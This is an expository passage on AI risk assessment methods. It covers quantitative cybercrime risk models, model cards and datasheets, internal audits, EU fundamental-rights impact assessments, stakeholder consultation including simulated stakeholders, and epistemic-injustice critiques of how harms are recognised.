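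Assessors can still estimate the probability in steps. Suppose they give a 50% chance that a system has a dangerous capability, a 10% chance that somebody misuses the capability if it exists, and a 4% chance that the misuse causes the harm. Multiplying these gives 1 in 500. A colleague who put the last figure at 10% would get 1 in 200, which falls in the same probability band, so they would not need to settle the disagreement.

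The bands hide moderate changes. The damage done by the invented criminals would not register on this scale, because both $2 million and $4.32 million fall below the lowest severity level. An analyst using SaferAI's method, by contrast, would report that the damage had more than doubled.

Wisakanto and colleagues accept this loss to cover more kinds of risk. They would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Their assessors work through a catalogue of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, means of acting and areas of impact, looking for harms under each heading. When several scenarios fall under one heading, the report card shows the highest risk level instead of an average, so mild scenarios cannot offset a severe one.

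Estimates can end up in the wrong band even when the bands are broad. The guide to the likelihood scale uses poker hands as reference points but swaps two of them. It puts a straight flush, with odds of about 1 in 72,000, in the band for 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and four of a kind, at about 1 in 4,200, in the next rarer band. Card odds are easy to check, but a misplaced estimate for a new kind of AI accident would be much harder to notice.

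### Nine cybercrime scenarios

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), SaferAI and its partners applied the six steps to nine cybercrime scenarios, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to states stealing secrets. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI. The nine who agreed worked on only one scenario, in which criminals lock and steal a small company's data and demand a ransom. Each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates, so the researchers had a language model play five invented specialists for the other eight scenarios.

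In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than with no AI. The largest increase was in email fraud by amateurs. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical AI that could complete every benchmark task. No single parameter explained the increases across scenarios.

The count of seven out of nine is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the count does not represent cybercrime in general. For eight of the scenarios, it also depends on a language model's estimates, which one human expert checked for implausible values.

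The two decreases, in espionage by states and in ransom attacks on large companies, are also doubtful. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and the researchers think this accounts for part of the fall. For example, under the PERT formula, a best guess of 3% with a range of 1% to 9% gives a mean of 3.67%. Narrowing the range to 2% to 4% lowers the mean to 3%, so the estimated risk falls by 18% with no change in the best guess.

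The researchers also had the simulated experts estimate the small-company scenario, to compare their estimates with the human experts'. The two groups' probability estimates differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The simulated experts often gave lower estimates for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, by as much as 70%. When multiplied together, the human estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts' estimates did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

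The human experts became less certain as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which makes sense because nobody has yet seen such abilities. The simulated experts showed no such pattern. They sometimes predicted a smaller effect from an AI that could do a harder task, even though they were told it could also do all the easier ones.

The human experts also made errors. One gave a figure a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same figure for every task. If the humans were still more accurate about quantities, the other eight scenarios understate the risk. However, the risk models assume that criminals have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not improve their methods, and both assumptions tend to overstate the risk. Jackson and colleagues also see a circularity, because the language models that supply the estimates are the same kind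 of system as those being assessed.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures and suggest using them to see directions and set priorities. But the ranking of scenarios can also be wrong. If simulated experts underestimate quantities but not probabilities, they will rank a scenario too low when AI mainly increases the number of attacks.

### Comparison, thresholds and disagreement

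Advocates of this approach argue that numbers let officials compare risks, for example by setting the expected damage from AI-assisted fraud beside that from better-studied risks in other industries. The same arithmetic helps to compare safeguards. In the invented example, cutting the success rate from 3% back to 2% would save $1.44 million a year, while cutting the number of attackers from 120 back to 100 would save $720,000.

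They also argue that numbers make limits enforceable. US aviation guidance from 1988 requires that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years for a single aircraft flying nonstop. A regulator can hold a design to that figure, whereas AI companies' own thresholds often use phrases like "meaningful uplift" that readers can apply differently.

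As Jackson and colleagues describe it, California's 2025 law on advanced AI covers risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the law gives a figure for the consequence but not for the probability.

A numerical limit for AI would be harder to apply than the aviation one. SaferAI's models do not produce a figure for total risk, because each scenario had to be narrow enough for experts to estimate. Jackson and colleagues report that experts at a workshop on the subject thought many current methods may in effect give a lower bound on risk, since they leave out scenarios. A lower bound above the limit shows that the system is too dangerous, but one below the limit does not show that it is safe, because the missing scenarios could put the total above the limit.

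Jackson, Raman and others have proposed a rival method designed to estimate the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a set threshold. It uses a Bayesian network that includes defences, which SaferAI's cybercrime models largely omit. The network gives less detail about individual attacks than SaferAI's models do, and it too depends on expert estimates where data are scarce. Workshop participants largely favoured building several models and comparing them. Two models might give different estimates of the damage but show that the same safeguard would reduce it most, which may be enough to make a decision.

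Advocates also argue that numbers make disagreement visible. Two experts who both expect AI to increase fraud "significantly" may have very different amounts in mind. If one puts the success rate at 3% and the other at 9%, they can see how much they disagree. Later data can also show that a numerical prediction was wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and later figures show no change, the model has to be revised.

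This argument seems the most convincing because it holds even when the estimates are poor. A bad estimate will mislead a regulator who bases a limit on it, but publishing the estimate gives critics something specific to correct. Nobody has yet been able to test these AI risk models properly against real outcomes, and whether to believe their probabilities in the meantime is a separate question.

### Linked parameters, extreme losses and diffuse harms

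Most current models treat their parameters as independent, although AI abilities tend to improve together. SaferAI's model, for example, does not link the success rate to the number of attackers, though a higher success rate would probably attract more of them. If a 3% success rate attracted 200 attackers instead of 120, the expected damage in the invented example would be $7.2 million. Estimating these links quickly becomes laborious, since 5 parameters form 10 pairs and 10 parameters form 45.

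Extreme losses cause a different error. An average of $200,000 per successful attack could come from 999 attacks that cost about $100,000 each and one that costs $100 million. An expert who had never seen the rare case would put the average at half its true value. Murray and colleagues concede that their method probably underestimates such risks, and they recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

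They believe the method would extend from cybercrime to biological weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI, because each involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. They do not claim that it would extend to bias or to diffuse harms that build up through cascading effects, such as labour market disruption.

The harm from an algorithmic hiring screen is hard to estimate because there are no attacks to count, and the losses are spread over many applicants who may never learn why an employer rejected them. Multiplying the number of wrong rejections by an average loss of earnings could greatly underestimate the harm if many employers bought the same screen. The same people might then be rejected by every employer that uses it, and the harm to them would be much greater than the sum of separate rejections.

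Wisakanto and colleagues try to include such harms. One of their examples is a medical system with a slight bias in its diagnoses. The errors accumulate with use, spread as other hospitals adopt similar models, and become harder to correct as doctors come to rely on the system. The assessors choose a likelihood band and a severity level for the outcome, but they usually have to rely on structured judgement for the steps that pass through society, because there is too little data for a calculation. The resulting risk level may look like the level for a better-understood harm, so readers have to check the assessors' written reasons to see how much evidence supports it.

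## Documenting systems and asking the people affected

Qualitative methods produce descriptions that help an assessor decide what to measure, what to change, and whether anyone should build the system.

### What qualitative methods can find

As a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, Joy Buolamwini found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She then worked with other researchers to measure the problem, according to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018). *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) reports that three commercial products that classified faces by gender had error rates close to zero for lighter-skinned men but as high as 33% for darker-skinned women.

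The arithmetic was simple, but somebody first had to think of splitting the results by skin tone and sex together. The best argument for asking a wide range of people about a system before its release is that they may notice a problem its developers would never have thought to measure. The measurement was still necessary, because Buolamwini's experience could not show how large the gap was or how many people it affected.

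Some harms occur even when a system makes no errors. *Assembling Accountability*, a report on impact assessments by the research institute Data & Society, gives the example of facial recognition. The technology can harm people when it fails, as when police arrest the wrong person, or when it works as designed, by discouraging people from attending a protest. An accuracy test would miss the second harm, and a more accurate system might make it worse.

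People who live with a system may also object to its purpose. Data & Society cite tenants who won a halt to facial recognition in their apartment building. An assessor who had asked them only how to make the cameras fairer would have missed their objection to using facial recognition at all.

### Datasheets and model cards

Gebru and colleagues proposed that datasets come with datasheets, like those that manufacturers of electronic components supply with test results and recommended uses. Their questions cover a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. They include whether the people in the data consented and whether the sample represents the larger population. For a hiring screen, the answer to the second question might be that the records cover only people the employer hired.

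Dataset creators should read all the questions in the datasheet before they collect any data, while they can still change their plans. The finished datasheet may contain enough information to reveal a lack of construct validity, but it does not prove validity, as Gebru and colleagues point out.

A model card describes the trained model in one or two pages. Mitchell and colleagues suggest nine sections:

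1. Model details
2. Intended use
3. Factors that may affect performance
4. Metrics
5. Evaluation data
6. Training data
7. Quantitative analyses
8. Ethical considerations
9. Caveats and recommendations

The section on intended use should also list uses to avoid. The quantitative section gives results for separate groups and for combinations of groups. Some gaps appear only in the combinations. Mitchell and colleagues cite a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, which hired women as secretaries and black people in its factories but no black women for either job.

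Both documents have room for ethical issues but give no guidance on how to recognise them, according to *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022). *EvalCards* (2025) adds that model cards predate today's general-purpose models and have no dedicated place for safety evaluations.

### How well developers document their models

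Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, has made model cards common. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used an automated tool to extract information about 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool found training datasets for 39% of the models, technical limitations for 17% and a safety-risk assessment for 10%. Models with both a research paper and a named dataset were better documented, with limitations listed for 49% of them, compared with 7% of models with neither.

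The tool also found no statement of intended use for any model, which is hard to believe. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 Hugging Face model cards and found that roughly 60% discussed uses to avoid and 65% mentioned safety evaluation. The samples differ, but the tool probably missed a good deal of information written in ordinary prose. Both studies found much more technical detail than safety information. More than 90% of the 100 cards described the model's architecture, while the safety sections were often superficial.

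Large companies also leave much undisclosed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave major AI developers an average score of 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher, so the scores partly reflect effort.

Critics complain that the results of qualitative documents are hard to compare, and the evidence supports them. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names in the documents they studied, and information about usage appeared under 97 of them. Their scoring system, which gives 45% of the weight to safety evaluation and critical risks, puts Anthropic at around 80%, while the Transparency Index ranks the company in the middle. The two scales give credit for different disclosures, so a buyer cannot treat either as a general measure of openness.

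Mamirov and colleagues propose a core of 20 to 30 standard fields. These would help buyers, but developers might fill them in without much thought, and Gebru and colleagues did not want their questions to become a checklist. A short common core followed by free text seems a reasonable compromise.

Another complaint is that nobody reads the documents. *Learning From the Best* (2026) describes an earlier study in which the 1,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had better documentation than the 1,000 least-downloaded. This is weak evidence that users read model cards, because well-known organisations may write better cards and attract downloads for other reasons.

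An unread datasheet can still be useful if writing it made the creators change the dataset. Gebru and colleagues consider reflection during the writing process the main benefit for creators, so they oppose automating it. Researchers are nevertheless automating documentation, as in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026). That paper mentions earlier interviews in which developers were selective about the ethical issues they documented. A language model might therefore help by pointing out empty headings, but it cannot recover a concern that the developers never wrote down.

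### Internal audits

A document is more likely to find a reader if somebody has to check it before release. Raji and colleagues designed such a check in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), to be carried out by a company's own auditors in five stages:

| Stage | What the auditors do | What they produce or collect |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ask what the product is for and whom it may affect | Ethical review, social impact assessment |
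| Mapping | Find out who is responsible for what, interview staff, start a list of possible failures | Stakeholder map, interview findings |
| Artifact collection | Gather the project's documents and identify missing ones | Checklist, datasheets, model cards |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail, then rate each risk by likelihood and severity | Test results, risk chart |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles and recommend changes | Action plan, design history, summary report |

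Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with an invented photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. During mapping, the auditors realise that the booth may exclude some autistic people and people from cultures with different norms about smiling. Testing then shows that it works less well for some under-represented groups. The company can both retrain the model on more varied faces and switch the smile trigger off by default, so that customers choose whether to use it. An engineer who looked only at error rates might not have considered the second remedy, because it leaves the model unchanged.

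Their other invented case is a tool that screens families for child abuse. The same five stages might lead the company to cancel the project, because a false alarm could separate a family and a child could die if the tool misses a case.

Internal auditors have access to staff and records that outsiders rarely see, but they also share their employer's interests. Raji and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and warn that an audit can become a way of managing the company's reputation. They recommend internal audits as one check among several. The two cases in their paper are invented, so they illustrate the procedure but don't show that it reduces harm in practice.

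### Impact assessments and Article 27

An impact assessment is a structured written examination of whom a system may affect and how. Governments have long required similar assessments of effects on the environment and privacy. Data & Society compared these and found ten components they all share, including who carries out the assessment, who can read it, whether the public has a say, and what happens to people who suffer harm.

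Like Rismani and colleagues, they separate a measurement from the harm that may follow. They call whatever an institution has chosen to measure an "impact", and they advise assessors to identify the harms before deciding what to measure.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act will require certain organisations to assess, before they use a high-risk AI system, how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The requirement covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover an ordinary private employer that uses hiring software, although the Act classes such software as high-risk.

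The organisation must describe:

- how it will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- what harm they might suffer
- how staff will oversee the system
- what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain

It must then notify a market surveillance authority of the results, and update the assessment when circumstances change.

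Nobody can yet judge how well this works, because the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Omnibus mostly gave the EU more time without fixing the AI Act, which she considers too demanding. The official questionnaire is still a draft, open for comment until 15 January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

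APDCAT, Catalonia's data protection authority, has released free software that rates four risk indicators for each right a system affects (Rijo, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, 2026). A method for EU-funded researchers has four levels of likelihood and four of severity for each right (Rijo, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, 2026). The method uses no numerical scores and, like the report card of Wisakanto and colleagues, avoids averaging.

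Article 27 of the EU AI Act does not require an organisation to consult the people affected. The Act's non-binding preamble suggests only that it could involve their representatives. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) treats participation as part of the method, but its advice to researchers is not official EU guidance. An official could complete the form alone and still comply, so the quality of the assessment will depend heavily on whether and how the organisation consults people.

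### Choosing whom to ask

Asking people for concerns rather than numerical estimates starts with a list of the system's stakeholders. For a hiring screen that uses games, this includes developers, recruiters, successful applicants, rejected applicants, and people who opened the first game and gave up. Yurrita and colleagues criticise audits that rely only on machine learning specialists, who can miss problems that arise in use.

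The list may also need to include people who never use the system. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied 499 publicly reported incidents involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video. Most of the incidents harmed people who were not using the system, such as the subjects of fake pornographic images. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents across all kinds of AI found instead that most harmed the person using the system.

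Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences between generative and older AI. The contrast may also be partly due to method, because they sorted the incidents by hand while the earlier researchers used language models. In either case, interviewing only users would be a poor way to assess an image generator.

Interviewees are rarely a representative sample, and even a small random sample would miss many problems. If a problem affects 10% of applicants, a random sample of 12 has a 72% chance of including at least one person who has experienced it (1 − 0.9¹²). For a problem that affects 1%, the chance is 11%. Researchers therefore seek out people whose experiences are likely to differ, for example through disability organisations or a list of rejected applicants.

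This kind of selection is good for discovering problems, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are. If 5 of the 12 interviewees complain about time limits, that doesn't show that 42% of applicants have trouble with them. A follow-up survey or test can estimate the actual share.

### Interviews, workshops and value sensitive design

Most researchers use semi-structured interviews, in which they prepare the main questions but also follow up on what the interviewee says. Raji and colleagues recommend interviewing staff this way, partly to uncover the values behind technical choices. For example, an engineer who set a hiring screen to avoid false positives has decided that interviewing an unsuitable candidate is worse than overlooking a good one, perhaps without thinking of it as a moral decision.

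Applicants usually find it easier to describe what happened to them than to assess an algorithm. "Tell me about the last game you played" is likely to get more useful answers than "Do you think the screen is fair?" Private interviews suit subjects such as disability or debt. Workshops let people react to one another, which helps reveal disagreements, but confident speakers can dominate, so organisers often ask everyone to write down their concerns before the discussion starts. Rejected applicants may speak more freely if the recruiters are not in the room.

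Value sensitive design, an approach associated with the computer scientist Batya Friedman, makes such conversations part of a larger process. Designers first work out whom a technology affects and which values are at stake. They then study what those people want and examine how particular design choices support or obstruct it. They move back and forth between these tasks as the product develops.

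Yurrita and colleagues apply the approach to algorithms by breaking each value down into criteria and then into checkable signs. One value is contestability, people's ability to challenge a decision. For a hiring screen, a criterion might be that every rejected applicant can get a human review. The signs might include a visible appeal link in the rejection email, a rule about who handles appeals, and the share of appeals answered within ten days.

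Yurrita and colleagues arrange the values in a circle to show which ones tend to conflict. For instance, checking a screening tool for bias against disabled applicants requires information that many applicants would prefer to keep private. The diagram cannot settle such a conflict, so Yurrita and colleagues want people with different standpoints to negotiate it.

Participatory problem formulation starts before anyone has decided what the system should predict. Suppose a warehouse wants software to identify applicants who will stay for two years. Workers might explain that people leave because the shift rota changes at short notice. A model trained on past departures could learn to reject parents and carers, whereas a more stable rota would keep more staff without any software. Managers are much less likely to welcome this advice once the company has bought the software.

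### Coding answers into themes

A few dozen interviews can produce hundreds of pages of transcript. Researchers analyze them by attaching short labels, called codes, to passages and grouping related codes into themes. A codebook, which lists the codes and their definitions, helps different people label the same passage in the same way.

Li and colleagues used this technique on incident reports. They built a first codebook from existing lists of AI harms. Two of them practised together on a random 10% of the incidents, then coded the rest separately. They met regularly to compare their work and discussed each disagreement until they agreed. The team ended up with 41 harms in 12 categories.

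Starting from existing lists makes results easier to compare, but it can lead researchers to force new problems into old categories. Li and colleagues avoided this by revising the codebook as they worked. They added one harm they had not found in earlier work, "overburdening ecosystems". For example, several magazines had closed their online submission pages because AI-written stories overwhelmed the editors.

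Another team could reasonably have drawn the categories differently. Li and colleagues published their codebook and coded examples, so others can at least check their choices.

### From a remark to a test

Suppose a rejected applicant with a hand tremor tells an interviewer, "I knew the answer, but I couldn't tap it in time." The researchers code the remark as "response speed". An older applicant who seldom uses a touchscreen and a third applicant with a cracked phone describe similar trouble. The researchers group the three remarks under the theme that the game may be measuring something the job does not need.

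The theme then has to become a requirement. A template in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2020) has a name and a description for each requirement, along with a record of whose needs the writers considered and how they resolved conflicts. The template is for datasets, but the format works equally well here:

- **Tapping speed.** For jobs that do not require quick hand movements, a delay of 0.3 seconds per tap must not change the result for more than 1% of applicants who pass.
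- **Stakeholders consulted.** Rejected applicants, recruiters and the game's developers.
- **Conflict.** The developers wanted a time limit to stop applicants from looking up answers. They agreed to keep one but make it longer.

An engineer can test this by adding 0.3 seconds to every tap in the recordings of 300 successful applicants and recalculating their scores. If 60 of the 300 now fail, the failure rate is 20%, far above the limit. The 80% comparison would probably have missed the problem, because few employers record who has a tremor and the auditor would have no group to compare.

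The 1% limit is a judgement that cannot be derived from the interviews. The applicants identified the problem, and they should also have a chance to say whether the requirement captures it.

### Consultation without power

Organisations can consult the people affected by a system and then ignore what they say. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients, opposed the city's welfare algorithm, but officials went ahead with a pilot. Data & Society notes that companies have strong economic reasons to keep accountability internal. It also asks who gains power through any impact assessment and who does not.

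A consultation can uncover harms even when participants have no power over the decision, but the organisation should not present it as evidence that they approved of the system. Before the consultation, the organisation can state which decisions are still open and whether it would consider cancelling the system. Afterwards, it can publish each concern with its response, including the concerns it rejected. Participants can then hold the organisation to what it said, although only a regulator, a court or a binding agreement can force it to act.

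Raji and colleagues want independent experts and marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review itself. They draw on standpoint theory, which holds that a person's social position affects what they can notice. People on the review board have more influence than people who are only interviewed, but a company that appoints the board can choose agreeable members.

### Simulated stakeholders

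Finding and interviewing real people is slow, and some researchers have tried using language models instead. Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues did this for three AI systems in *Who Sees the Risk* (2025). They had OpenAI's GPT-4o list the main kinds of people who would use each system or be affected by it, such as surgeons, patients and nurses for a medical diagnosis tool. They inserted each role into a one-sentence description of the system and reworded the sentence in six ways. A second language-model tool then selected the relevant risks from a fixed IBM catalogue of risks.

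A risk counted for a stakeholder only if the tool selected it for every rewording that had produced any risks at all. The researchers recorded a conflict whenever at least one stakeholder differed from the others:

| System | Simulated stakeholders | Risks considered | Risks with a conflict | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | 8 | 30 | 20 | 67% |
| Medical diagnosis | 9 | 47 | 10 | 21% |
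| Autonomous vehicles | 9 | 25 | 14 | 56% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that a stakeholder's role strongly influences which risks they perceive. That may well be true of people, but these figures are poor evidence for it, because the scoring rules can count chance variation as conflict. If the tool selected a particular risk 80% of the time, whatever the role, it would select that risk under all six rewordings only about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). Eight identical stakeholders would then show a conflict over it about 91% of the time.

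The low figure for medical diagnosis is just as hard to interpret, because a risk that every stakeholder dropped counts as agreement, and the strict rule caused most stakeholders to drop most risks. Much of the apparent consensus among doctors, nurses and patients may consist of risks that the tool selected for some rewordings but not others.

The design has a more basic problem. Given a description such as "surgeons using an AI medical diagnosis assistant", the tool shows which risks a language model associates with those words, not what surgeons think. Because the tool could choose only from IBM's catalogue, no simulated patient could have raised a harm that the catalogue lacked, as Buolamwini did with face recognition or the magazine editors did with AI-written stories. Yadav and colleagues did not compare the results with the views of real stakeholders, and they concede that simulated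 ones may not capture the complexity of real situations.

SaferAI did make such a comparison, and its simulated cybercrime experts matched the human ones better on probabilities than on quantities. These experts answered narrow questions about a subject with a large literature. A language model probably has much less text to draw on when it imitates a rejected applicant, since few people write about why they abandoned a job application.

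Simulation may still be useful for preparing interviews. Yadav and colleagues also had software generate the reasons behind each answer, both the conditions that support a risk and the considerations that count against it. One simulated stakeholder might be reassured by human review while another still worries. An interviewer could take that disagreement to real doctors and patients and ask how often anyone overrules the system.

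## Asking whose knowledge counts as evidence of harm

A rejected applicant's complaint can improve a risk assessment only if the assessor believes it and has somewhere to record it. Epistemological frameworks address both conditions. The three works that Rismani and colleagues classify as epistemological concern how datasets record race, how colonial history can be used to anticipate harm, and what explanations contain. All three draw on the view that people's social position affects what they know.

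### Race as a measurement

Fairness researchers usually treat race as a fixed attribute with a handful of values. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, object that race is a social construction. They mean that people created the categories through law, politics and conquest, and could have drawn them differently. They don't mean that race is unreal, since the categories still affect where people live and how the police treat them.

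The US government has changed how it classifies people by race and ethnicity several times, so a person's official category could change even if nothing about the person did. In 1960 the census stopped relying on interviewers' judgement and asked people to identify their own race. A federal directive of 1977 listed Hispanics as one of five standard groups. Its 1997 revision treated Hispanic origin as an ethnicity instead of a race, and let people report more than one race.

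Hanna and colleagues adapt a list from the sociologist Wendy Roth, who separates several dimensions of race:

| Dimension | How researchers measure it | Outcomes it may suit |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | Open question about how people see themselves | Voting, social networks |
| Self-classification | A box that people tick on a form | Population change, disease rates |
| Observed race | Another person's judgement, from appearance or after talking | Discrimination, criminal justice |
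| Reflected race | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype | Skin colour, hair, facial features | Discrimination, segregation |

The dimensions of race can differ for the same person. A police officer deciding whom to stop reacts to appearance, while a landlord on the telephone may react to an accent or a surname. Hanna and colleagues therefore want researchers to state which dimension they measured and why it suits the question. They cite a comparison of five ways of measuring race, each of which led to a different conclusion about social inequality.

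They also criticise metrics that require equal rates across groups, because these treat the groups as interchangeable. A ten-point gap counts the same whichever group is worse off and whatever its history. This criticism seems weaker than the one about measurement, because treating the groups alike makes the calculation easy to check, and a court or employer can still consider history when deciding how to respond to the gap.

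Hanna and colleagues want to keep racial statistics, and they value results broken down by group. They reject a proposal to replace race with "race-like" categories that an algorithm would derive from patterns of segregation. They argue that people would still interpret the new categories as race, and that a measure based on housing might be of little use in studying employment or the courts.

### Colonial history as a source of foresight

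In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) look to the past for warnings about new technology. Their main concept is coloniality, the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. They borrow the terms "metropole" for a centre of power and "periphery" for the people and places with less power. A technology company can be a metropole, with its users on the periphery.

"Decolonial AI" suggests five places to look for colonial patterns: automated decisions, low-paid data labelling, trials of unfinished software, national AI policies, and development projects. In each, an assessor compares a present arrangement with a historical one. Britain, for example, used its colonies as laboratories for new medical practices. An assessor who knows this history would ask where a company plans to test a new system, whether the law in its own country would allow the same test, and who will benefit if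 the system works.

Their clearest case is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. They write that it tested its tools on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because data protection was weaker there, and intended to use them later in the United States and Britain. That order fits Nigeria better than Kenya, whose 2017 election came after the American one of 2016. Even so, asking why the company had chosen Nigeria and Kenya would have been useful before either country's election.

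Decolonial theory is better suited to suggesting scenarios that an assessor should investigate than to forecasting. It has no known success rate as a forecasting method. Mohamed and colleagues chose cases where harm had already come to light, and they did not count foreign trials that went well. They also warn against reducing the world to "the West and the rest" and against speaking on behalf of the oppressed. They acknowledge that data labelling brings income and flexibility as well as low pay and poor protection.

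One of their remedies is "reverse tutelage", in which the centre learns from the periphery. Their example is software that scores online comments for toxicity. Users exposed its faults, and the developers documented improvements in later releases.

### Explanations that include people

Most explanations of AI systems describe how the model reached its output. *Expanding Explainability* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2021) proposes adding social transparency, a record of who did what with the system's earlier recommendations, when, and why. A recruiter might see that a colleague overrode the hiring screen last month because a hand tremor had slowed the applicant down.

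They explored the idea with 29 people who used or worked on AI systems. Each played a salesperson using a mock pricing tool that recommended a price of $100 and listed the reasons. The participants chose a price and rated their confidence. They then saw how three colleagues had handled the tool's recommendations, and could revise both the price and the rating.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | $110.70 | $73.80 |
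| Average confidence (out of 10) | 6.4 | 8.3 |

Twenty-six participants lowered their price and 24 became more confident. Ehsan and colleagues interpret this as greater caution based on a fuller view of the situation. But the study had no comparison group and no real customer to show whether $73.80 was a better price. One of the colleagues in the scenario was a director who had sold below cost to keep a client, and several participants took this as permission to do the same. The results are therefore also consistent with groupthink, a danger participants raised themselves. They also worried about privacy, too much information, and whether busy doctors would bother to write comments. One security analyst pointed out that some employers would use the records for surveillance. Ehsan and colleagues describe the study as formative, meaning it was intended to develop the idea rather than evaluate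 it.

One practical advantage of social transparency is that an organisation can add it without changing the model, even if nobody can inspect how the model works (*Explainable AI Reloaded*, 2024).

In the pricing study, however, the record held only colleagues' views. A rejected applicant would not normally write in or read such a record. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes explanation as teamwork that takes time, and suggests that a human intermediary convey explanations to the people affected. The intermediary could also carry their objections back. Without such a channel, an organisation runs a risk that *Explanations as governance?* (2021) warns about: experts feel reassured by giving and receiving explanations while nobody in particular is responsible for understanding the social context.

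### Standpoint theory and epistemic injustice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* calls situated knowledge, meaning knowledge that reflects the perspective of the person who has it, the central concept of feminist epistemology. Donna Haraway, a historian of science, made the phrase well known in the 1980s. She argued that everyone sees the world from a particular position, but warned against romanticising the view of people with little power.

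Standpoint theory makes the stronger claim that some positions of social disadvantage "can become sites of epistemic privilege", in the words of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*. Sandra Harding and other philosophers and sociologists adapted the theory from the Marxist idea that workers can understand capitalism in ways their employers cannot. Research that starts from those disadvantaged positions may reveal things about powerful people as well as about the disadvantaged.

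Many standpoint theorists distinguish a perspective, which everyone has, from a standpoint, which people achieve by thinking critically about their situation. A rejected applicant knows that the timer ran out, but she probably has to compare experiences with others to realise that it excludes people with tremors. A recruiter who made the effort could reach the same understanding.

The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term epistemic injustice in 2007 for wrongs done to people as knowers. She described two kinds. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker too little credit. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when society lacks the shared concepts that people need to understand or describe what is happening to them.

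*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) illustrates testimonial injustice with the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. After the city switched its supply to a polluted river, residents reported that their tap water was discoloured and smelled of sewage. Officials repeatedly dismissed the complaints until academic researchers found alarming levels of lead. *Equity Bias* (Lockwood, 2026) illustrates hermeneutical injustice with Fricker's example of women in the 1960s who were sexually harassed at work but had no name for it, so other people misunderstood or dismissed their complaints.

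Some critics who share Fricker's aims say she did not fully acknowledge Black feminist scholars who had explored similar ideas before her. Kay and colleagues report this criticism but still use her framework because they find it expressive and it has shaped later work on algorithms.

The problem with algorithms may be that people believe them too much. Kay and colleagues cite a prisoner who was refused parole after a COMPAS assessment and stayed in prison even after giving officials evidence to support his case. Hiring software can also contribute to hermeneutical injustice, because each applicant sees only their own result. Applicants who cannot compare their rejections may never learn that they share a problem, let alone name it.

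Lockwood goes further and argues that developers should not think of bias as an error. In her view every system reflects somebody's knowledge, so developers should openly include more perspectives instead of trying to be neutral. But she also cites diagnostic tools that misdiagnosed women with liver disease at twice the rate of men because most of the training data came from men. This is an error by any standard, and comparing error rates is a good way to detect it, though more perspectives might have prompted somebody to make the comparison sooner.

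### The argument for changing risk assessment

These ideas support an argument with four premises:

1. A risk assessment covers only the harms that somebody has listed, in categories that somebody has chosen.
2. What people notice and can name depends partly on their social position.
3. The people who assess a system usually occupy different positions from the people it is most likely to harm.
4. Assessors tend to give too little credit to reports from people with less power.

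Therefore, an assessment that relies only on the assessors' own knowledge will tend to miss or underrate harms to people with less power.

The first premise is close to a truism, and Kaplan and Garrick conceded much of it when they added a category for unforeseen scenarios. However, software can search for unusually high error rates in groups that nobody had thought to check. It can only search the data it has, though, and a dataset of successful hires contains nothing about people who gave up during the first game.

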